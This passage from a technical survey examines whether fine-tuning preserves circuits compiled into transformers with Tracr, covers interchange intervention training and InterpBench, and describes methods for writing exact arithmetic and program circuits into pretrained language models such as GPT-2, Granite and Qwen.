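After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, retraining at 0.0001 was enough to restore the network's ability to count a's. After fine-tuning at 0.1, even retraining at 0.001 failed. Jain and colleagues conclude that the large rate had damaged the compiled skill. They also compared the fine-tuned compiled networks with a baseline that had learned from scratch to count b's and was then trained to count a's. The baseline succeeded only at a rate of 0.01, and even then it needed substantially more steps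 than the compiled networks.

Quick relearning shows that the weights are close to a solution for the old task, but not that any module is intact. Suppose fine-tuning made only the minimal edit, so that the MLP in block 0 marks b's instead of a's. The module that marked a's no longer exists, and the MLP's output is wrong for the old task on every string that contains either letter. Yet the network could relearn the old task very quickly, because it has to change only the few weights that determine which letter gets the mark.

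Failure to relearn after training at 0.1 is also ambiguous. It may come from one stuck attention head as easily as from general damage, because compiled heads are hard to train once they select the wrong tokens. At Tracr's default margin of 50 between a selected token and BOS, the softmax passes on a gradient of only about $e^{-50}$ (calculated here). If training at 0.1 pushed a head's scores that far in the wrong direction, almost no gradient would pass through that head during relearning, even if every other module were still intact.

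The compiled network may learn faster simply because it starts with an exact counting mechanism, whereas a network trained from scratch may count in a messier way that is harder to redirect. A more informative baseline would be a third network compiled to count c's, fine-tuned at 0.01 to count b's, and then trained to count a's. If it learned as quickly as the network that had originally counted a's, the shared counting mechanism would explain the quick relearning without a surviving detector of a's. If it learned more slowly, something specific to a's must have survived in the network that first counted them.

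### The sorting module is less robust

The results for the max identifier are very different. When it is trained without correlated strings, its accuracy on the new task first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on uncorrelated strings | Accuracy on correlated strings | Sorting pattern in block 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1% | 82.6% | kept |
| 0.001 | 28.5% | 20.2% | distorted |
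| 0.01 | 52.6% | 0.2% | distorted |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 34.5% | distorted |

At the lowest learning rate, the head in block 0 still attends to the letters it needs for sorting, and the head in block 2 now attends to the letter at the new rank. Jain and colleagues describe this as a change to the reading function that leaves the sorting function undisturbed, which is what someone who plants modules would hope for. But the reading head itself may not have changed. If the MLP in block 1 now marks a letter that has a different number of earlier letters, the original reading head will attend to that letter. This minimal edit to the program would produce the same pair of attention maps.

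At the three higher rates, training distorts the sorting. Jain and colleagues explain that the head in block 2 can then no longer find the right letter. This accounts for the poor accuracy at 0.001 and 0.01 but not for the 99.3 percent accuracy at 0.1, so the network trained at that rate must produce the right answers another way.

The results on correlated strings suggest that the new method learned by the network trained at 0.1 is not general. The correct answer for these strings is still the letter at the new rank. When training included no correlated strings, the network that kept its sorting module got 82.6 percent of them right, compared with 34.5 percent for the network trained at 0.1. Judged only on uncorrelated strings, the second network would look better. Jain and colleagues report these numbers but do not discuss the contrast, which may be the most direct evidence in their results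 that keeping a planted module has practical value. When a fifth of the training strings were correlated, the network trained at 0.1 reached 92.0 percent on correlated strings, so it could learn these cases from examples.

The shortcut had little effect on the network with the intact sorting module. At a learning rate of 0.0001, its accuracy on uncorrelated strings was between 88.6 and 97.1 percent for every share of correlated strings, including 100 percent. The counting network's accuracy at the same rate fell from 28.7 percent to almost zero. A possible explanation is that the max identifier already computes how many earlier letters each letter has, so the true solution is as close to the compiled weights as the shortcut is. To count b's, the counting network has to change its first active module, and the gradient must pass back through the attention head and the MLP that converts averages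 to counts. Jain and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The same learning rate can thus be the best choice for one compiled program and one of the worst for another, so researchers can't assume that one rate will preserve every module. Each setting also has only a single result, with no measure of variation between runs, so small differences between rates or correlations deserve little weight. Large differences, such as 91.1 against 28.5 percent, are less likely to be due to chance.

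### How far the general conclusion holds

The paper's abstract states broadly that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". Most of the results on compiled networks are in an appendix, and the main text calls the findings consistent across all settings. The sorting module is a clear exception, because three of the four learning rates distorted it, including 0.001, which Jain and colleagues label "small". The counting network, which could not be revived at a rate of 0.1, is a weaker exception, because they consider that rate large and limit their claim to sufficiently small ones.

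Part of the disagreement comes from how Jain and colleagues define "capability". In their definition, a network has a capability if a trained linear readout can recover the right result at some layer, for all inputs within a stated domain. A planted module must meet a much stricter standard, because a linear readout can succeed even after the result has moved, changed its encoding or lost its role in the output. So fine-tuning could preserve every capability and still invalidate the specification of every planted module. Jain and colleagues describe linear probes only for the networks that learned their tasks, so it is unknown whether the compiled networks with distorted sorting still meet the definition.

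If a compiled network can fit all the new training data by adding a small correction to its old output, training at a moderate learning rate tends to leave the old computation largely in place and add the correction. Otherwise, the result depends on the learning rate and the program. Training may repurpose a module, damage it, or replace it with something that works only on inputs similar to the training data.

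### Networks that learned their skills

Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiment with transformers that had learned to count, each with six blocks and about three million parameters. They generated the training strings of a's, b's and c's with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of random rewriting rules that build a string step by step. Each input began with tokens that named the task and the letter, so the network could keep several skills without conflict. Requests to count b's made up between 0.1 and 30 percent of the counting requests in pretraining, and this share determined how well a network could count b's before fine-tuning.

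The networks were pretrained for 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned on b's for 10,000 steps at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. The table shows their accuracy on uncorrelated strings after fine-tuning.

| Share of b requests in pretraining | Correlated strings in fine-tuning | Counts a's | Counts b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | all | 17.5% | 0% |
| 30% | none | 97.5% | 100% |
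| 30% | all | 41.2% | 19.6% |

Because the input now specifies which letter to count, worse performance on the old task is a real change in behavior. A network with plenty of practice on both letters kept both skills, while one that had rarely counted b's learned to count them but got worse at counting a's. More surprisingly, the network in the last row counted b's correctly 99.9 percent of the time before fine-tuning, but training on correlated strings alone led it to use the shortcut.

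In most settings, linear probes recovered the number of a's from the networks about as well as before fine-tuning. Recovery dropped clearly only when b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was the higher of the two that Jain and colleagues focus on. After fine-tuning at the lower rate on correlated strings, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill. The change in the compiled network was similar but even more concentrated, in a single weight.

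Relearning took only 100 to 1,000 steps when the network had practiced both letters in pretraining. It took about 3,000 steps when b's had been rare, compared with 4,500 for a baseline that had never learned to count a's. This one-third reduction is modest support for the view that the old skill was only hidden. Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the skill deliberately by training networks to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Probes could still recover the correct count, and the networks relearned the old task about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning.

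In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of relearning by testing the fine-tuned network without training it again. They gave the counting task three interchangeable names. In pretraining, the first name appeared with all the letters and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using only the first name. The network could no longer count a's under that name, but it still counted them perfectly under the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. The whole mechanism for counting a's must therefore still have been working, and fine-tuning had changed only when the network used it.

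To test a more realistic case, Jain and colleagues pretrained language models with 91 million parameters on short children's stories, then fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. One method filtered stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data, and two variants also added the instruction to include a twist to stories without one. After fine-tuning, probes found nearly as much information about twists in the models as before. The models were then trained on stories with twists. Those fine-tuned with filtering alone at the higher learning rate went from writing twists in 44 percent of their stories to 81 percent within 30 steps. Models that had never seen a twist in pretraining rose from 12 to 31 percent in as many steps and needed 3,000 steps to reach 81 percent.

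The individual percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories and has a standard error of around ten points (inferred here). A classifier with 92 percent accuracy judged whether each story had a twist. The advantage over models pretrained without twists is still large at 30 steps for most fine-tuning methods. Jain and colleagues also cite Kotha and colleagues (2023) and Prakash and colleagues (2024), who studied other models and also concluded that fine-tuning is unlikely to change a model's capabilities.

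The learned networks support the general conclusion better than the compiled ones do, but they can't show what happens to modules. Nobody knew beforehand which heads and neurons counted the a's, so a probe or a relearning curve can show that the skill survived but not that it stayed in the same components. In the compiled networks those components were known, but the networks had no instruction token and could express only one skill at a time. A compiled program that reads from its input which letter to count would combine the advantages of both. After fine-tuning it on b's, an experimenter could prompt the network to count a's without changing the weights, and check whether the planted head still supplied the answer.

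## Training a network to keep a known circuit

Jain and colleagues trained their compiled networks only to produce correct outputs, so what happened to each planted module depended on the program and the learning rate. A researcher who needs a module to keep its function can add that requirement to the training loss. At each step, the researcher swaps an internal value between two inputs and penalizes the network if its output doesn't change as the program specifies.

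So far, people have used this method on compiled transformers mainly to train new networks that imitate them. The new networks start from random weights, so the method transfers a circuit to a different network and does not preserve the original modules.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. The experimenter first decides which component $\Pi(V)$ of the network $M$ should hold each variable $V$ of the program $P$. Each training step then makes the same interchange intervention on the program and the network, with base input $b$ and source input $s$, and compares the two outputs:

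$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(P, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

The gradient flows back through the run on the base input and, through the replaced value, into the run on the source input. Weights before the replacement can therefore receive gradients from both runs. Training pushes the chosen component to produce a value that still works in another context, and pushes later layers to use that value.

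A small example from Geiger and colleagues computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the answer is "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is right on all four inputs. To match the program, $h_1$ should hold the first input and $h_2$ the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing $h_1$ with its value from the source gives the program two ones, so it returns "true". The network returns "false", because 0.45 + 0.5 is only 0.95. Its output differs from the program's in six of the 32 possible cases, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25 percent.

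A single training update raises the IIA to 100 percent. It increases the weights 0.45 and 0.5 by about 0.05 each and slightly changes the bias and the output weights, so the same swap now clears the threshold by 0.13 (calculated here). But the other two weights stay at 0.05, so each hidden unit still contains a little of the wrong input. The IIA can be perfect despite such interference if it is too small to flip an answer.

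Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap on $V$. The converse is false, since the AND network reached 100 percent while its loss was still above zero.

They also tested the method on a harder task. An image shows four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. In the test images, some digits appeared in places where they had never appeared in training. After ordinary training, accuracy was 99.1 percent on the training images and zero on the test images. Intervention training raised the test accuracy to 93.9 percent and the test IIA from 20.6 to 94.9 percent. Much of this improvement depended on also swapping values between different places in the image, which relied on knowing that a digit means the same thing in each place. Without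 those swaps, test accuracy was 0.09 percent.

### A loss for the components that should do nothing

Intervention training never touches components that the experimenter has not assigned to a variable, so they can take part in the computation unnoticed, as in the $3x+2$ network. Gupta and colleagues closed this gap with strict interchange intervention training, which adds a strictness loss. For a component $N$ that matches nothing in the program, and the correct output $y_b$ on the base input, it is

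$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, N)\big)$$

A third loss, for behavior, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one. The table shows all three losses for `sort_unique`, with 3 5 4 2 as the base input and 2 3 4 5 as the source input.

| Loss | Value replaced in the new network | Output it should give |
|---|---|---|
| behavior | none | 2 3 4 5 |
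| aligned intervention | output of the MLP assigned to `target_pos` | 3 5 4 2 |
| strictness | output of a head with no assigned step | 2 3 4 5 |

The compiled network, whose weights stay fixed, acts as a teacher by supplying the target outputs, including those under intervention. Gupta and colleagues assign each compiled layer to the same layer of the new network, each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in that layer, and each compiled MLP to that layer's MLP. Their original algorithm updates the new network's weights three times per batch, once for each loss.

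### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Eighty-five of them imitate compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection, TracrBench. The last network carries out a simplified version of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. The main evaluation covers this network and 16 of the others.

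The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so the strictness loss has spare heads to act on. Gupta and colleagues also halved the internal dimension of each head. They trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task until the 16 main networks scored 100 percent on both IIA and its strict version on a separate validation set. This usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

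When the same networks were trained with the strictness loss's weight set to zero, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output, even though the assigned components passed their interventions. With the strictness loss, the median effect of outside components was zero in every network. The largest effect of any outside component was 9 percent, in `frac_prevs`, and no other network had one above 4 percent. `frac_prevs` was also the hardest to control, needing a strictness-loss weight of 10, compared with 0.4 to 1 for the other programs.

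Training succeeds less reliably than these final scores suggest. When Gupta and colleagues repeated training from ten random starting points on seven tasks and stopped after 20 passes over the data, the scores had standard deviations of 7 to 9 percentage points on average, though some tasks hardly varied. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark of interpretability methods, trained a name-completion network of the same size for 70 hours on a much faster graphics card, after a search for good loss weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* ran strict training on 30 candidates from TracrBench and kept only the eight that passed its reconstruction check.

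Gupta and colleagues also wanted the new networks to resemble "natural" ones, their term for networks that learned their task in the ordinary way. They compared the networks in two ways.

| Network | Distance of its weights from natural weights | Similarity to natural networks under pruning |
|---|---|---|
| compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| intervention training without strictness | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| strict training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

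The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between histograms of the weights for `frac_prevs`, where zero means identical histograms. For the similarity score, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, and removed the components it rejected at various thresholds. They then correlated the resulting accuracy with that of a natural network, averaged over five tasks. Either kind of training makes the networks much more similar to natural ones. Strict training does slightly worse, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret.

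The pruning test is more convincing than the histogram comparison. Shuffling the numbers in a weight matrix would destroy the program but leave the histogram unchanged, so similar histograms are weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

Circuits also became harder to find. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks how much the output changes. In almost all cases, it identified the components of a circuit at least as well in the compiled network as in the strictly trained one. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in the trained networks were very small, perhaps because training had continued until scores were perfect. This may explain why some methods that rely on gradients did badly. In later tests of three methods on InterpBench, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72 to 81 percent of the errors were real connections that the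 method had missed. Someone who lost the record of what each component does would therefore be more likely to miss part of the circuit than to include a part that doesn't belong.

### What strict training leaves open

A compiled module's specification covers every valid input, whereas strict training checks only samples. The validation sets contained between 4,000 and 24,000 inputs (calculated here), and a perfect score on such a set may guarantee little. The `frac_prevs` network scored 100 percent in validation, yet one component outside its circuit changed its output in 9 percent of the test interventions. A difference in tolerance between the two measurements may account for part of this. Some of the 69 networks that Gupta and colleagues added later fell short of a perfect score even in the reported results. One that counts how often each token occurs has a strict score of 99.62 percent.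 Components outside its circuit therefore sometimes affect its output, which rules out a proof that they never do.

Sampling is unnecessary for the smallest programs. For example, the original `frac_prevs` has 1,024 full-length inputs, which give only about a million pairs for each variable (calculated here).

Like strict IIA, the strictness loss can miss an outside component that contributes a constant, and the network may come to depend on it. Gupta and colleagues set outside components to zero one at a time in the network that compares the shares of opening and closing parentheses. Zeroing the median component changed the output in 75 percent of cases, and zeroing at least one of them changed it every time. Replacing all outside components at once with their average values reduced accuracy to zero on `frac_prevs`, at a tolerance of 0.05, and to 63 percent in a network that only had to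 copy its input. These results show that the circuit can't simply be cut out and expected to run alone, but they don't prove that the circuits are wrong, because such replacements are unreliable.

Strict training assigns program steps to whole heads and whole MLP layers, so it omits some of the detail in a compiled network. The training loss is the same whether a head does its step through the positions it attends to, the information it copies, or both. The loss also doesn't constrain how the new network encodes `target_pos`. When Tracr has merged two modules into one MLP layer, training replaces both outputs together, so the loss doesn't measure whether the new network keeps them apart (inferred here).

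Each InterpBench network does only one task, and not all the tasks are good tests. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the networks available in 2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others had only memorized their answers. They considered five tasks the most robust, including `frac_prevs` and the comparison of parentheses.

### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also tried to train several known circuits into one transformer. They wrote four small programs by hand. One checks whether parentheses are balanced, one whether opening parentheses outnumber closing ones, one removes consecutive duplicates, and one removes every token that has appeared before. A token at the start of each input names the task, and the plan reserves one attention head for reading it. The circuits have separate heads but share MLP layers. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that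 single neurons would come to be used for several tasks, as they often are in language models.

Only interventions that swap values between inputs from different tasks can train the head that reads the task token. But these swaps can give a program tokens it doesn't know. If the experimenter moves the task token from a parenthesis problem into an input made of letters, the parenthesis program receives letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced these with random tokens from the program's vocabulary.

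Almost all random strings of parentheses are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" is about 99 percent accurate on them. The training set therefore includes many balanced strings, along with strings that are unbalanced for different reasons. This mix also makes an intervention more likely to change the answer.

Gupta and colleagues made training more stable by adding the three losses together and updating the weights once per batch. This failed with the optimizer's default settings but worked once they made the influence of past gradients decay faster. They also replaced random subsets of the idle components in the strictness loss. They used both changes for their later networks.

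Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the trained networks but had no time to test whether any neuron serves several tasks. The loss does not show this either. Replacing the output of a shared MLP replaces its contribution to every circuit at once, so two circuits could interfere inside the layer without increasing the loss, as long as the answers are correct (inferred here). A proof about one of these circuits would need a bound on that interference.

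### One program at many sizes

Because the new network doesn't inherit the compiled weights, it can have almost any size. Sun and Toneva's 100 variants of each program for recognizing permutations have two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Sun and Toneva prefer this method to the linear compression of Lindner and colleagues, which they describe as largely unfaithful to the original program. They base this on the low cosine similarity between layer outputs, which is weak evidence that modules have stopped working.

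The similarity score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer to it than another program's variants are, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as they would be if the two programs were the same. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, so a network's own variants were closer in roughly 79 percent of comparisons. Sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01, so a network's own variants were closer more than 99 percent of the time (both percentages are calculated here). Variants of the same program scored high with each other despite their different sizes.

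This suggests that strict training transfers more than the right answers. All six programs give the same answers, so if only the outputs had carried over, the variants of a sorting program should look no more like each other than like a counting network. But Sun and Toneva were testing the measure, and they assumed that the training had worked. Their reported accuracy of at least 96 percent for the variants measures only outputs, and similar activations do not establish that a variant has a working module in a known place. Showing that would require interchange interventions on each step.

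### Protecting modules during fine-tuning

The two obvious ways to keep the original modules through further training are to freeze their weights or to add the strict loss to the fine-tuning loss. A search found no experiments that apply either method to fine-tuning a compiled transformer, so the case for each rests on reasoning and related results.

A frozen module always computes the same function of its input, but training other parameters can still change that input and what later layers do with the module's output. Lindner and colleagues froze every module while they trained the compression matrix, and the encoding of `target_pos` still seems to have changed.

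An experimenter could protect the module's inputs too. If the columns of $B$ are orthonormal and span the directions that the module reads, every component that has no business writing there can have its output $o$ replaced by $o(I - BB^\top)$. This removes exactly the part that would disturb the module. Doing the same for the output directions stops other components from overwriting the result. But the network must still be able to learn. If the experimenter freezes all the modules and a final readout that reads only protected directions, training can't change the answer at all. Something has to stay open, and an open readout lets the network bypass the module. (This scheme is worked out here and untested.)

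In the counting program, the best part to leave trainable is the MLP that marks every a, since marking b's instead would solve the new task. But freezing the rest might protect the counting head perfectly and still prevent the network from finding a new use for it. A compiled head passes back almost no gradient about tokens it doesn't select, so the MLP would get hardly any signal to start marking b's.

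The strict loss is difficult to use for a different reason, which is that it requires a program that predicts the right output under each intervention. If the experimenter can write such a program for the new task, compiling it is easier than fine-tuning. If not, the loss can only enforce the old program, which conflicts with the new task unless a token in the input indicates which task to perform. With such a token, the experimenter could apply the aligned and strict losses to requests for the old task and an ordinary loss to requests for the new one. This would protect the module's role in the old task but would not make the network use the module for the new task.

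The most encouraging related result comes from Geiger and colleagues, who added their intervention loss while fine-tuning BERT, an already trained language model, to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When they assigned the program's variable to layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100 percent. Training on extra examples also gave perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. An intervention loss can thus shape an existing network during fine-tuning. But here it taught BERT a structure that earlier tests had found only in part, and the training did not include the strictness loss.

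Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask whether strict training could make GPT-2 small do almost all of its name completion inside the known circuit. In the closest later experiment, *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important connections from pretrained models and trained a small add-on to restore the original outputs through the connections that remained. The experiment did not specify which components should perform each behavior. In 30 of 32 cases, across four behaviors and eight models, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than the best ones found without training. For name completion, the trained circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with roles known from earlier research. A comparable circuit found without training had 61 heads, 36 of them with no known role. The model's original weights stayed frozen, but the add-on could still change what each head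 did, so freezing the weights in this way does not protect a module.

Senthil Kumar undid any round of training that lowered task accuracy or general language ability beyond a fixed limit, because performance often stayed stable for many rounds and then collapsed after a single cut. With a penalty in the loss instead, training might have traded that performance for a smaller circuit. Undoing failed rounds could also be useful for compiled networks, whose attention heads fail suddenly too. An experimenter could test every planted module with interventions at regular intervals during fine-tuning, and return to the last saved weights as soon as one fails.

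## Exact modules placed inside pretrained language models

A compiled transformer runs only its program. Inside a language model, the same program has to share layers, normalization and a vocabulary with learned abilities that nobody has fully mapped. To put the program there, researchers have either trained the language model until its activations encode the program's variables or calculated the weights and written them in directly.

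### Distilling programs into GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large. They wrote three RASP programs and compiled each with Tracr. The first counts the x's in a string, and the second adds two numbers of up to three digits. The third recognizes strings in which each kind of bracket balances on its own, even if different kinds cross, as in "[(])".

They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 for each program, with a loss of three equally weighted parts. The first rewards correct answers, and another penalizes changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text. The remaining part compares the two residual streams. If $h_i$ is GPT-2's stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled network's stream after its own layer $i$, and $k$ is the number of compiled layers, this part is

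$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{alg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(1 - \cos(R\,h_i,\ c_i)\big)$$

The linear map $R$, which they trained along with GPT-2, translates from the larger stream to the smaller one.

GPT-2 could satisfy this loss and still get its answers some other way. To discourage that, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the stream after layer $k$ into the part that $R$ reads and the rest, and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example. Later layers could then get information about the current example only from the planted variables. This reverses the usual interchange intervention by swapping everything except the variables under study.

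The three models scored 99.9 percent on brackets, 99.2 on counting and 95.0 on addition, up from almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same penalty on web text scored slightly higher, at 99.7 to 100 percent. Language ability hardly changed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 569.7 on a Shakespeare corpus before training and at most 572.4 afterwards.

To decode a variable, Vergara-Browne and Soto apply $R$ and pick the variable's dimension with the largest entry. On "[(])", the decoded number of unclosed parentheses is 1 after "(", still 1 after "]", and 0 after ")", as the program requires. But this method always returns a legal value, even when the variable is only faintly encoded. The loss specifies which variables must be present after each layer but not which head or MLP computes them, so the modules that compute them in GPT-2 are unknown.

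The causal evidence is limited. For the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that hold the final answer hurt accuracy more than adding equally strong noise to random directions. This suggests that later layers use the answer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the intermediate counts. Tests on unfamiliar inputs are more informative because the compiled program's behavior on them is known.

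| Test inputs | Compiled program solves them | Injected model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| brackets with the last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| bracket strings three times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| brackets of a new kind | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| counting in strings of x's only | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| counting with every y changed to z | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| additions that carry through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |

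(Three further tests, all beyond the compiled programs, defeated both methods, with scores below 7 percent.)

The counting program ignores every letter except x, so changing y to z can't affect its result. The injected model almost always failed after this change, so it isn't running the program. Its advantage on brackets is large, but the program itself can't solve two of the three bracket tests, so the program alone can't explain success on them. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that a fully injected algorithm should work on all inputs. They did not train the models further after the injection, so nobody knows how long the decoded variables would last under further training.

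### Why a full residual stream has no free room

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah calculates arithmetic circuits and writes them into two language models without any training: IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuit's variables need directions of their own in the residual stream, and the obvious idea is to carve them out of the existing ones. If the columns of $U$ are $K$ orthonormal directions, carving replaces each stream vector $h$ with $h - UU^\top h$. The average squared loss is

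$$\mathbb{E}\,\|UU^\top h\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top \Sigma U) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=d-K+1}^{d} \sigma_i$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ and $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$ are its eigenvalues, the average squared activity along its principal directions. If a stream has three such directions with activity 10, 4 and 1, deleting one of them loses at least 1 out of 15. Deletion would be free only if some eigenvalue were zero, and in these models none is.

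The inequality doesn't imply that the loss is large, and like PCA it measures activity rather than importance. The actual damage has to be measured, and for carving, Sah reports that measurement only on Granite. Arithmetic accuracy here is the share of 1,200 problems in which the first integer the model writes is correct.

| Version of Granite | Arithmetic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 15.7% | 14.3 |
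| carved along existing coordinates | 1.7% | 44,801 |
| carved along directions computed from the activations | 97.5% | 1,743 |
| widened by 1,140 new dimensions | 97.1% | 14.3 |

With well-chosen directions, the carved model did arithmetic as well as the widened one but could no longer produce sensible language. It failed all 50 tests that required it to continue a sentence after the answer. Even emptying 48 directions, under 2 percent of the width, disturbed next-token predictions 43 to 69 times as much as widening did.

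GPT-2 was not damaged in this way in *Tracr-Injection*, although its residual stream stayed the same width. Training could rearrange what the stream already held, whereas the inequality applies to deleting directions without changing the rest. Letting the circuit overlap with existing variables would avoid deletion but bring back interference.

### Adding dimensions instead

Sah therefore widens the residual stream from 2,560 dimensions to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. All weights between the old and new dimensions are zero, so the circuits have their own dimensions, as in an uncompressed Tracr network. The circuits need only 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06 percent of either model.

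The two halves still affect each other's scale through normalization, which divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size. For the language half, the average now runs over $d+K$ dimensions instead of $d$, and Sah corrects this by multiplying the normalization weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, or 0.83 for Granite. Without the correction, perplexity on a set of 30 documents rose from 42 to 82 in Granite and from 30 to 276 in Qwen. With it, the relative change in a layer's input is at most about half the ratio of the circuit's squared length to the language half's squared length. If that ratio is 0.001, language values shrink by no more than 0.05 percent (calculated here).

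The circuit has the harder problem, because normalization multiplies its numbers by an unknown factor $\lambda$ that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah gives it a reference dimension whose true value is 1. Normalization multiplies the reference and any other value $x$ by the same $\lambda$, which gives $r = \lambda$ and $v = \lambda x$, so the ratio $v/r$ is still $x$. An MLP layer has no division, but these models use gated layers that multiply two numbers together, and a bank of gates can divide through the identity

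$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{SiLU}(-e^u r)\,(-e^u v)\,du = \frac{v}{r}$$

SiLU is the smooth gate function $s/(1+e^{-s})$. Changing $\lambda$ shifts the integrand sideways and leaves the area under it unchanged. The network replaces the integral with a sum over at most 39 gates, each scaled about 1.7 times as strongly as the one before. When Sah used a single scale instead, arithmetic accuracy fell to 8.3 percent in Granite and 20.0 percent in Qwen. Simplifying how the circuits move values between positions lowered it to 15 percent in Granite and 51 percent in Qwen.

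In the full setup, the circuit supplied the right digits for 99.17 percent of problems in Granite and 100 percent in Qwen. The problems were signed addition, subtraction and multiplication with numbers of up to six digits. For comparison, Sah trained small add-on weights in the unmodified models on 12,800 examples, and these reached 42.2 percent in Granite and 61.7 percent in Qwen.

The models' written answers were correct slightly less often, because the circuit switches off after its last digit and the language model takes over. Given "5284 + -57=", the circuit in Granite correctly wrote 5227, but the language model then appended the 84 from the prompt, giving the wrong answer 522784.

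An earlier design had a worse version of this problem. It wrote answers one digit at a time, whereas Granite's tokenizer normally groups up to three digits into one token. On 60 word problems, accuracy fell from 68.3 to 36.7 percent. In 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, the circuit's arithmetic was correct but Granite then miscopied the result, for example writing 64 as 6.4 or 25 as 225. Writing answers in the usual digit groups raised accuracy to 70.0 percent. Testing the circuit alone would have missed this error. A specification for a module inside a language model therefore has to cover the form of its output as well as the value.

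### Rounding and carries

Multiplication involves partial sums of up to 81, and the circuit determines how many tens to carry by comparing each sum with thresholds at 9.5, 19.5 and so on. Because the sums are whole numbers, a carry is always correct if the error stays below 0.5. Sah derives worst-case errors for several number formats, including BF16, the 16-bit format in which language models commonly run.

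| Format | Worst-case error at 81 | Carries guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | under 0.15 | yes |
| 32-bit, with weights stored in BF16 | under 0.24 | yes |
| TF32, a faster variant on graphics cards | under 0.31 | yes |
| BF16, with sums accumulated in 32 bits | 1.43 | only for values up to 28 |

Between 64 and 128, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so a single rounding step can use up much of the margin.

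In practice the errors were much smaller than the worst case. On sums between 32 and 81, Sah measured errors of 0.12 to 0.50 in Granite, which changed a carry in about 1 percent of products. For −348 × 29, for example, the circuit gave −9082 instead of −10092. All five carry errors in one set of 1,200 problems disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen made no carry errors in 400 multiplications, because its tokenizer supplies one digit at a time and the circuit receives each digit as four bits. These are good results for BF16, but only the 32-bit bounds can be used to prove that every carry is correct.

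The guarantees also depend on the software that runs the network. The circuit's gates should output exactly zero when the circuit is idle, but a common compiler option that speeds up exponentials makes their outputs nonzero.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compiled a small story-writing network into extra layers of a Qwen model. They avoided all rounding in BF16 by keeping every intermediate value a whole number no larger than 256, which BF16 stores exactly. They did not fine-tune or quantize the merged model.

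### Quantizing the language weights but not the circuit

Sah's software can store the circuit separately and run it alongside the language model, passing only the total vector length between them, so the two can have different precision. With the language weights quantized to 8 or 4 bits and the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic, Qwen kept its 100 percent accuracy and Granite kept its 97.2 percent. Quantization affected the language model more than the circuit, lowering Granite's score on a set of science questions from 75.5 percent to 75.0 at 8 bits and 65.0 at 4 bits.

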